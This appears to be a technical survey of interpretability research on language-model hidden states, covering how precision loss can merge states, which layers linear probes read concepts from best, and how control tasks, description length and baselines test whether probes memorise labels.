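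Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved a general version. They compared a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, their final states get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of numerical precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

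When asked for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at around 300 digits, the kind of error one would expect from rounding. Barbero and colleagues report no access to Gemini's hidden states, so the link to rounding is an inference from Gemma.

This doesn't contradict Nikolaou and colleagues. Their theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a fixed maximum length, and allows distances to shrink as prompts get longer. Their random sample of ordinary text and code was also unlikely to contain two long strings of ones that differed by a single digit.

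Later work has clarified what causes the convergence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) distinguishes it from rank collapse, in which states at different positions become alike as a network gets deeper. The convergence that Barbero and colleagues found depends instead on the length of the input. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the difference between an original and an extended sequence quickly approached zero after six layers of standard attention. A variant that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero kept the sequences distinct.

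Von Strauss found a milder form of the effect on larger sets of prompts. As the context got longer, the hardest pairs to separate moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. Von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights instead of its hidden states. A model with rounded weights can still produce finely graded states, whereas rounding the states can make two nearby ones identical.

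### When a probe can no longer find the token

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, describe a loss of token information that begins in the early layers. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at each position or one of its neighbours. Accuracy for both the current and previous tokens dropped sharply within the first several layers at the last token of multi-token words and names like "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

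Feucht and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model replaces the tokens of a word or name with a representation of the whole. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these helps much with meaning once the word is complete. They also checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training. This is unlikely, because the first and middle tokens of the same names showed no comparable drop.

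The drop shows that general-purpose linear probes lose access to the token, but "erasure" is still too strong a word for it. Each probe had to work for all kinds of tokens, so it would fail at the end of a name if the model encoded the token differently there. SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, and some of those prompts very probably contained words of several tokens. A probe trained only on the last tokens of names might recover some of the lost accuracy.

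*You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that similar tokens in a LLaMA model often end up in overlapping regions of the deeper layers. Overlapping groups are hard to separate with a flat boundary, even if no two states are equal. The paper's remedy lets attention draw on several earlier layers. This made the tokens easier to separate in the vectors that attention copies, but not always in the hidden states.

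### Which kind of loss applies to "wife" and "brother"?

The results describe different losses, and a better reader can overcome only some of them:

| Evidence | Kind of loss | Can a better reader help? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tokens missing (Zhao and colleagues) | Less usable information | Yes, in principle |
| Tighter clusters by next token (Wu and Papyan) | Partial geometric collapse | Yes |
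| Token identity fades in names (Feucht and colleagues) | Less information usable by linear probes | Yes |
| Long runs of one digit (Barbero and colleagues) | Information loss at the limit of precision | No, once rounding makes the states equal |
| Some prompts with 4-bit states (von Strauss) | Information loss | No |

Neither rounding nor token erasure is likely to destroy the distinction between "wife" and "brother" in a short sentence. Wind's figures imply a model size of roughly two bytes per weight, and therefore 16-bit numbers. In bf16, rounding changes each coordinate by at most 0.4%, so it moves a state of length 700 by less than 3 units, while two states of that length with a cosine of 0.99 are 99 units apart. Token erasure is unlikely to matter because each word is a single token.

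## At which depth are concepts easiest to tell apart?

Classifiers built on a language model's hidden states usually use the last layer. This would be the best choice if concepts became easier to tell apart at every layer, as they did in the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed. But a language model's last layers prepare its prediction of the next token, so they might blur distinctions that don't affect that prediction. Those distinctions could then be easier to detect halfway through the network, even if they are still present at the end.

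### Thirty-two tasks at every layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which measures how well vectors represent whole texts. Nine tasks compare the similarity of two sentences' vectors with human ratings. Ten train a classifier for labels such as emotion or intent, six group texts by topic, four rank candidate texts by relevance, and three detect pairs of texts with the same meaning. The models included the decoder-only transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the attention-free Mamba, and BERT, which reads text in both directions.

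On average, the best intermediate layer beat the last by 2 to 16 percentage points, and it was often near the middle of the network. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the last, but this is weaker evidence because it compares the last layer with the best of all the others. If 24 layers were equally good, chance would usually put one of the other 23 ahead of the last. Chance has much less effect on an average over 32 tasks, and it can't plausibly explain a gap of 16 points.

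Skean and colleagues computed seven measures at each layer to explain the result. Prompt entropy, dataset entropy and effective rank describe how many directions the states spread over. Curvature describes how sharply the path through successive token states turns. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME describe how well a text's vector withstands typing errors.

Entropy is central to their explanation. Let $p_j$ be the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th of their main directions. Then the entropy is

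$$S = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The entropy is 0 if all the states lie along one direction and $\ln k$ if they spread equally over $k$ directions. In Pythia, the entropy of the tokens within a prompt dips sharply in the middle layers, close to where the model does best on the tasks. BERT's entropy stays high in all layers, and Mamba's changes less than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues propose that training on next-token prediction makes the middle layers discard noise and keep the information that matters.

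The dip is poor evidence for this, because a single massive activation can cause it. In the earlier example, a prompt's first state has length 1,000, its other 99 states have length 10, and all 100 are at right angles to one another. The entropy is 0.10. If the first state also had length 10, the entropy would be 4.6, even though the other 99 states would be unchanged.

The seven measures track task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, but two quantities that change smoothly over a few dozen layers will often be correlated, whatever the reason. DiME, curvature and InfoNCE tracked performance best in Pythia-410M, but in BERT the best were LiDAR and dataset entropy.

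In four image models that don't predict a sequence, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the parts of an image in order, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training explains the difference. It can't be the only cause of a middle-layer peak, though, because middle layers also beat the last one in BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words.

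A broader explanation is that the last layers specialise in whatever task the model learned and become less useful for other tasks. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They probed an image model on pictures very unlike its training data, and the middle layers did best. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on these pictures, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers.

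### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a language model's layers into three phases. In the first, which takes up at most about 20% of the depth, attention spreads broadly over the earlier tokens and mixes their information. The second phase runs from the layer where a massive activation appears on the first token to about 85% of the depth. In these layers, many attention heads focus on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the others, so tokens exchange less information.

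In the last phase, the first token's state goes from over a thousand times the length of the other tokens' states to less than ten times, mainly because the other states grow. Attention heads now focus sharply on particular positions, such as the current token or the one before it. Qwen3-4B fits the start of this scheme well, since its massive activations appear in layer 7 of 36, or 19% of the way through.

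The best depth depends on the task. Next-token prediction, measured with the logit lens, keeps improving up to the last layer, but linear probes are most accurate at earlier layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In five models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was highest in the middle layers. They also repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger models than Skean and colleagues had used. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where it was 10% to 20% better than in the early and late layers.

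Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps with such tasks because it keeps a few important directions and discards the rest. Their evidence is that the peak falls within the second phase. But that phase covers 65% of the network, so a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two times in three. Removing the massive activation and checking whether the probes get worse would test the claim more directly. They did remove it, but they report only the effects on entropy, attention and the states' lengths.

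### How much better are the middle layers?

The advantage shrinks when every task uses a trained classifier. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine models on 24 classification tasks covering 31 languages. They averaged the vectors of a text's tokens and trained a logistic regression on the result. Besides the hidden states, they tried vectors from inside each layer. The most useful were usually the normalised states that a layer passes to its multilayer perceptron. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

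| Model | Hidden states, last layer | Hidden states, 60% depth | Normalised states, 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

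Using a different depth would not have helped much. In Qwen3-4B, the model Wind used, moving from the last layer to 60% of the depth gained only 0.1 points, and in the smallest Llama model the last layer was better. Even when Odonnat and colleagues chose the best layer for each model afterwards, the hidden states gained only about one point on average.

This is far less than the 16 points at the top of Skean and colleagues' range. The models, languages and kinds of task all differ. Of the 32 tasks in the earlier work, 22 compare vectors by their cosine or distance, without training a classifier. Shared components and outlier coordinates distort such comparisons much more than they hamper a trained classifier. The last layers may therefore distort the geometry much more than they reduce what a linear probe can read. This distortion probably doesn't fully explain the drop in late layers, since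 the trained probes of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also did worse there.

Normalisation mattered more than depth. It raised accuracy by 2.7 points in Qwen3-4B at 60% of the depth, although it adds no information about the text. It only divides each state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number. (The two vectors also come from slightly different points in the layer, before and after the multilayer perceptron's update. But the normalised states did better across the layers, so the update is unlikely to explain the gain.)

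The averages also hide differences between tasks. The normalised states at 60% depth beat the last layer's hidden states in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task. Odonnat and colleagues chose the depth and the type of vector after seeing these results, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new models.

### Different concepts peak at different depths

Studies of single concepts disagree about whether distinctions become harder to detect in the late layers. The clearest case of a late decline is concreteness, the difference between words like "table" and words like "justice". *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) used human ratings to build four tests for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. One contrasted very abstract words with very concrete ones, and the others contrasted words with closer ratings. Probe accuracy rose quickly in the early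 layers, peaked in the middle and declined later.

A result for concreteness also depends on which words the researcher compares. Probes separated the most concrete words from the most abstract well even in shallow layers, which isn't surprising, because a word's input embedding already identifies it. Among the finer contrasts, words in the middle of the scale were the easiest to separate and words at the abstract end were the hardest.

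The same distinction can also become clearer with depth in one model and fade in another. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) compared idiomatic sentences with conventional ones in two models with about a billion parameters each. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distinction was weak in the early layers, became easy to read in the middle-to-late layers and stayed that way. In Gemma-3-1B, it was clearest at the input and in the early layers, then faded.

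Whether "kick the bucket" is an idiom depends on how the words combine. The input embeddings contain no information about context, so a probe that succeeds on them must be relying on which words the sentences contain. The fading in Gemma's later layers may therefore mean that vocabulary becomes harder for the probes to recover, while the model's grasp of idioms changes across layers in some other way.

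*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the level of thinking that a text calls for, using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational research scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. Accuracy rose with depth in all the models tested, without a late decline, and the levels stayed separable once they became so. The paper infers that later layers preserve this structure instead of recomputing it.

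The paper trained a new probe for each layer, so high accuracy at every layer doesn't show that the model represents a distinction the same way throughout. Suppose a distinction lies along the first coordinate at layer 15 and along the second at layer 25. Two separately trained probes could both score 100%, even though the direction has changed. A stricter test would apply the layer-15 probe to layer 25 without retraining it.

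*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) computes the difference between the average hidden states for concrete and abstract nouns at each layer. It then uses singular value decomposition to find a few directions that summarise these differences across all layers, and tests whether one of them is enough.

### Where truthfulness and toxicity seem to form

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which each of four concepts takes shape, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy. They used the difference of class means at the last token as each layer's probe, and picked the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most from the previous layer, provided that accuracy there was close to its peak.

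| Concept | Layer in Gemma-2-2B (of 26) | Accuracy there | Layer in Llama-3.2-1B (of 16) | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 1 | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | 9 | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 15 | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 14 | 90.9% |

For Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues conclude that truthfulness is strongest in the middle layers, while sentiment and toxicity consolidate in later ones. The layer reported for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B means little, because its 55.2% accuracy is barely better than guessing between two equally common classes.

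In both models, probes could detect toxicity from the early layers on, so a late jump in the score doesn't mean that a concept is easiest to read late. The score also grows with the length of the state, which tends to increase with depth, so the score can jump even if the two classes become no easier to separate. And because the criterion uses only the positive examples, the scores of the negative examples may have jumped as well.

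Palit and colleagues chose the steepest rise because they wanted to find where the model builds a concept, and a layer can score well simply by retaining information from much earlier layers. However, the layer where a concept forms may not be the layer where it is easiest to tell apart. By their criterion, sentiment on SST-2 forms at layer 21 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, whereas the accuracy of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' probes on the same dataset peaked in the middle layers of other models.

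Probes can detect toxicity in early layers because vocabulary can reveal it. The examples paired toxic sentences with polite versions of the same content, so the probe couldn't rely on topic. Palit and colleagues broke the model's computations down into simpler components and found that two in the first layer explained much of the variation in the probe's confidence. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs.

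Put side by side, the results show no standard depth and no standard loss:

| Concept or task | Model | Where it is easiest to read | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 embedding tasks (Skean and colleagues) | Several, including Pythia and BERT | Often near the middle | 2 to 16 points |
| 24 classification tasks (Odonnat and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Little difference between 60% depth and the end | 0.1 points |
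| The same 24 tasks | Llama 3 8B | 60% depth rather than the end | Just over 1 point |
| Concreteness | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | Middle layers | Accuracy falls |
| Idiomatic sentences | Llama-3.2-1B | Middle-to-late layers | None |
| Idiomatic sentences | Gemma-3-1B | Input and early layers | Fades gradually |
| Level of thinking | Several | Later layers | None |
| Toxicity (Palit and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | From the early layers on | At most 8% by layer 22 |

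The earliest decline of all is the one that Feucht and colleagues found for token identity at the ends of names.

### How a depth profile can mislead

Cosine similarity and probes can give opposite results about which layers of a model best separate concepts. Holmström and colleagues found that average cosines in the Qwen3 models fall sharply only in the last two layers. Concepts would therefore look more alike in the middle layers than at the end if judged by raw cosines, but the probes for concreteness did best in the middle. Standardising the coordinates first makes cosines less misleading.

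The depth at which a distinction appears also depends on the token position. In "My wife is", a probe at "wife" could score 100% on the input embeddings, which would suggest that the model represents the distinction from the beginning. A probe at "is" would begin at chance and improve in later layers, which would suggest that the distinction emerges there.

The two positions may also differ at the end of the network, because the choice between "wife" and "brother" affects the word after "is" more than it affects "is" itself. The two concepts could therefore become harder to tell apart in the late layers at the noun, but not one token later.

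Averaging over all the tokens avoids having to choose a position, but massive activations can then dominate the average. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, and the first token's hidden state has 300 times the norm of each of the others. That state contributes at least six times as much to the average as the other 49 together. Since it is nearly the same for every text, the average is mostly a constant vector divided by the number of tokens, so it mostly reflects the text's length. The effect would be strongest in the middle layers and would make concepts look harder to tell apart there than they are.

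Odonnat and colleagues leave special tokens out of the average, which solves the problem in models that put a start marker before the text. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so its first word would stay in the average. Normalising each state before averaging gives all tokens roughly equal weight, which may be one reason the normalised states did so much better in this model. It can't be the only reason, because Llama 3 1B has a start marker and gained even more from normalisation.

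Probe training can also favour some layers. Probes on short states need larger weights, so a penalty on large weights restricts them more than probes on long states. Because states tend to lengthen with depth, this can create or exaggerate a rise in probe performance over the early layers. The measure of separation in *The Concept Allocation Zone* avoids this problem because it doesn't change when all the states in a layer get longer by the same factor.

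Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used no penalty, but they trained every probe at the same learning rate for a single pass through the data. A layer could score lower just because its probe needed more training, for instance if its states had a large shared component. Standardising the states and tuning each layer's probe separately, on data outside the test set, would make the comparison fairer.

The last point on a profile can be misleading. For models such as Llama and Qwen3, the widely used Transformers software library returns the last layer's states after the final normalisation, but the other layers' states without it. If a researcher plots this output directly, a sudden jump or drop at the last point could come from either the change of layer or the change in scaling. Odonnat and colleagues avoided this by taking the last layer's states before the final normalisation.

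### Reading several layers at once

A probe can use more than one layer. Odonnat and colleagues list methods that combine all the layers, either with learned weights or with a small attention mechanism that sets how much each layer contributes. Combining layers can recover distinctions that are no longer present in the last layer, such as those between the belief states that Shai and colleagues studied.

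The drawback of joining the states from all layers is that the probe has many more adjustable weights. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the joined vector has 92,160 coordinates. This raises the number of randomly labelled texts that a linear probe can fit from 2,561 for a single layer to 92,161.

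## Did the projection find the distinction or learn it from its training data?

A projection that separates "wife" from "brother" may use a difference that Qwen3-4B encodes consistently, in which case it should also work on words outside its training data. Or it may have memorised a separate position for each training word. Wind's results fit both explanations because they probably come from tests on the training words.

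### A projection can fit arbitrary targets

Suppose three words have hidden states with a large shared component and a small component of their own:

| Word | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| wife | (10, 1, 0, 0) |
| brother | (10, 0, 1, 0) |
| carburettor | (10, 0, 0, 1) |

The hidden states for "wife", "brother" and "carburettor" have a cosine of 0.99 with each other. A researcher wants a linear projection that puts "wife" with "brother" and keeps "carburettor" apart. In one solution, the first output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and the second output is the fourth coordinate. This sends "wife" and "brother" to (1, 0) and "carburettor" to (0, 1). If someone mixes up the targets so that "wife" belongs with "carburettor", a projection can still fit them perfectly by adding the second and fourth coordinates and keeping the third alone. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that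 the targets were related to the hidden states.

This works whenever the training vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let the columns of a matrix $H$ be the hidden states and the columns of $T$ the desired outputs. Then

$$B = T\,(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top$$

gives $BH = T$ exactly, whatever $T$ contains. Up to 2,560 hidden states of Qwen3-4B can be independent, and Wind's 500 word pairs contain at most 1,000 different words. High cosines between the states don't prevent a perfect fit, although they make the weights in $B$ larger.

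Wind used a network with two layers, each 2,560 units wide, and a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On a limited set of words, such a network can do anything a linear map can, because the first layer can add a constant large enough to keep every number positive and the second layer can subtract the constant's effect.

The projection could therefore have matched similarities that belong to the wrong words. If "wife" gets the input embedding of "carburettor" as its target, "brother" gets that of "Tuesday", and so on through the list, some setting of the weights still reproduces all the similarities. (It is safer to shuffle the words than the similarities themselves. Shuffled similarities can make impossible demands, for example that two words nearly coincide with a third but point in opposite directions.)

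This proves that the projection could have memorised its targets, but not that it did. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a clear case of memorisation in a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to decode answers from a model's hidden states. The right answer was among the network's top ten predictions for less than 10% of test examples. The paper attributes 0.72 of the training score (maximum 1) to memorisation.

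### Random labels as a yardstick

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on labels that no language model could have learned. Hewitt and Liang started from part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "wife" might always be an adverb. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

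They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using nearly 40,000 sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it learned the arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones. Reducing it to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags and made the arbitrary ones harder to memorise. Dropout, a popular safeguard that switches off random parts of a probe during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity. In a second task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on, the large network did slightly better on the arbitrary version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

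Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets low scores this way, but it takes high selectivity as evidence that the hidden states encode the property. That inference is too strong, because a selective probe may still be detecting some other property that varies with the labels.

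The score on random tags also depends on the hidden states, since a probe can't predict the tag assigned to "wife" unless the word can be identified from its hidden state. In ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was 96.6% accurate on real tags, slightly less than in the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

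*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, which is the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on random ones. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the language model, got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the hidden states may have contributed to the probe's score on random tags.

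The objection matters a great deal for "wife" and "brother". Wind's word-level projection is meant to recover which word the text contained, and a control task with one random label per word requires the same information, so a high control score could be a sign of success.

Controls can also test for other shortcuts, such as relying on a state's position in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning into a run without the reasoning. A probe predicted which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states from the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real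 probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more examples or a far more complicated rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob using as few bits as possible.

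In one version of the method, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

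Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of a probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The $h$'s are the hidden states and the $y$'s are their labels.

Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences, each about either a spouse or a sibling. Encoding the first 10 labels takes 1 bit each. If the probe learns enough from those 10 examples to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of the other 90, those labels take 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits. If someone had labelled every sentence by tossing a coin, the probe would have nothing to learn and the total would be 100 bits. For a probe that reached high accuracy only after 80 examples, the total would be between 24 and 100 bits.

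Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors, without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

On the input vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but encoding those tags took nearly twice as many bits as encoding the real ones. Ten probe sizes and designs were tested with these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and therefore removes units the probe doesn't need. On vectors from the model's first layer, the probe was left with hidden layers of 55 and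 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Similarly, if a projection trained on 50 words can predict the similarities among 50 new words, the hidden states follow a simple rule. If it has to be trained on each new word, it is building a lookup table.

### Unseen words and unseen concepts

The most direct way to guard against a probe that only memorises a label for each training word is to test it on words that never appear in training. Such a probe would perform at chance on the new words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the characters in words, splits its data this way and argues that it therefore doesn't need control tasks.

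Shuffled labels are much less informative when the probe is tested on new data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) shuffled the training labels of a probe that separates reasoning from memorisation, and its accuracy on held-out examples fell to 48.75%, about chance. This is a useful check for leaks, such as the same example appearing in both the training and test sets. But it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because shuffled labels give the probe nothing it can apply to new examples. Hewitt and Liang's random tags can measure that capacity because each word keeps its tag in the test sentences.

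New words may still be too easy a test if they closely resemble the training words. Training a probe on "brothers" helps it with "brother", and training it on a dozen family words exposes it to most kinds of family sentence. Researchers can make the test harder by leaving whole categories out of training, as Sakata and colleagues did when they tested their maps of places on two unseen continents. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the characters and wording of its stories and kept entire types of scenario out of training, so that a probe couldn't succeed by relying on a familiar setting.

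### Untrained models and plain text as baselines

Even a probe that works on new words may succeed because of information already in the network's input. Like Hewitt and Manning, Hewitt and Liang checked this with an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained input vectors. A linear probe on the untrained network's output got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was much lower for the untrained network (20.6 compared with 31.4), which suggests that its probe relied more on recognising individual words.

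Training made a larger difference in some tasks. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, Voita and Titov found an accuracy of 86.4% on ELMo's first layer and 77.6% on a random version. For parts of speech, the accuracies were closer, at 97.8% and 95.7%. Both random versions kept the trained input vectors, so these comparisons measure only what training adds beyond those vectors. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) instead uses a model with randomly initialised weights as a practical lower bound for its probes' performance.

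Another baseline predicts the label from the text alone, without the language model. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) compared probes with classifiers that used only how often each piece of text occurred, giving rarer pieces more weight. Both had to separate yes-no questions from questions with words like "who" or "when". In English, the probe got 97.3% right and the best text classifier 83.6%. In Arabic, which often marks yes-no questions with a particle, the probe got 85.7% right and the text classifier 97.4%. Because the text alone was enough to predict the Arabic labels so well, high probe accuracy there would have been weak evidence that the model understood questions.

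An even simpler baseline is a text search. Poliakov and Shvai (2026), in *Probe, Don't Prompt*, trained a probe to identify which of 49 news outlets a question referred to. It got the exact set of outlets right for 90.9% of questions, while searching the text for the outlets' names scored 88.0%. The probe's advantage came from questions whose correct answer was no outlet. On the rest, the text search scored 90.8% and the probe 90.6%. The best layers were among the first four, as one would expect for information that appears explicitly in the input.

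A text search also separates "wife" from "brother" perfectly, so recovering the word from the hidden state at its own position can't show that the model has added anything to the input. The result would be more informative for distinctions that the word alone doesn't settle, such as whether "partner" means a spouse or a business associate.

### Should a probe be as strong as possible?

The safeguards above favour simple probes, or at least penalise complicated ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a hidden state $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

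$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

As with usable information, the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains when the probe makes the prediction. A better probe leaves less uncertainty, so its bound is closer to the true value. On this view, it is a false choice to ask whether the hidden states encode a property or the probe has learned the task, because the probe can learn the task from the states only if they contain the information.

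Pimentel and colleagues also object to rewarding selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a table that returns the training tag for a known word and the most common tag for any other. Rewarding selectivity favours probes that do poorly on the control task, so it penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising a lot, starting with its words.

Their alternative is to compare the hidden states with a simpler source of information, fastText vectors, which represent a word identically in every context. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty before seeing any vector was 3.61 bits. FastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT's states to 0.23, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. For labelling grammatical relations, it did better in all eleven,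 but by no more than about 12%.

In several languages, BERT scored worse than fastText on parts of speech. In theory this can't happen, because BERT's states also identify the word. The strong probes learned less well from BERT's states with the data available, so the results depended on how easily a probe could extract the information, even though the experiment was designed to measure only whether the information was there.

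Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information the states contain. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues has largely answered this for ordinary short prompts. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that under a mild assumption BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and they suggest that research should turn to how easily that information can be extracted. Selectivity and description length instead try to measure this ease of extraction by testing whether the states are arranged so that a simple rule works, which a memory system needs if it has to handle new words.

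Neither position justifies judging the projection on the words it was trained on. The lower bound must be estimated from predictions on new data, where a probe that has memorised its labels tends to make confident mistakes. These mistakes can make the estimated information negative.

### When a probe reads a different concept

A simple probe that works on new examples can still be detecting a different distinction from the intended one. "Wife" and "brother" differ in gender as well as family relation, so a probe trained on sentences about wives and brothers could score 100% by detecting whether the person is a woman. Testing the probe on "husband" and "sister" would reveal this. A probe that detects the relation will group "husband" with "wife", while one that detects gender will group it with "brother".

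Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address correlated features by reversing the direction of the probe. Their Encoding Probe starts from known features of the input and predicts the hidden state. It uses ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. The measure of failure is the share of variance in the hidden states that the prediction misses:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

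$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors, and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation. The researchers fit the regression with all features, then remove one group and fit it again. If the unexplained variance rises, the group contributed information that the remaining features couldn't replace.

They applied this to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary probe on the basic wav2vec2 model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Each figure is from the best layer for that task and gives every class equal weight. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, comparing these accuracies can't show which feature shapes the hidden states more. Using the Encoding Probe, they found that speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity in every layer.

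Shen and colleagues trained a version of the model further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, removing speaker identity from the features left almost all the variance unexplained, while removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify sounds in those layers better than a baseline that always guesses the most common one. A probe may therefore read information that accounts for almost none of a hidden state's variation.

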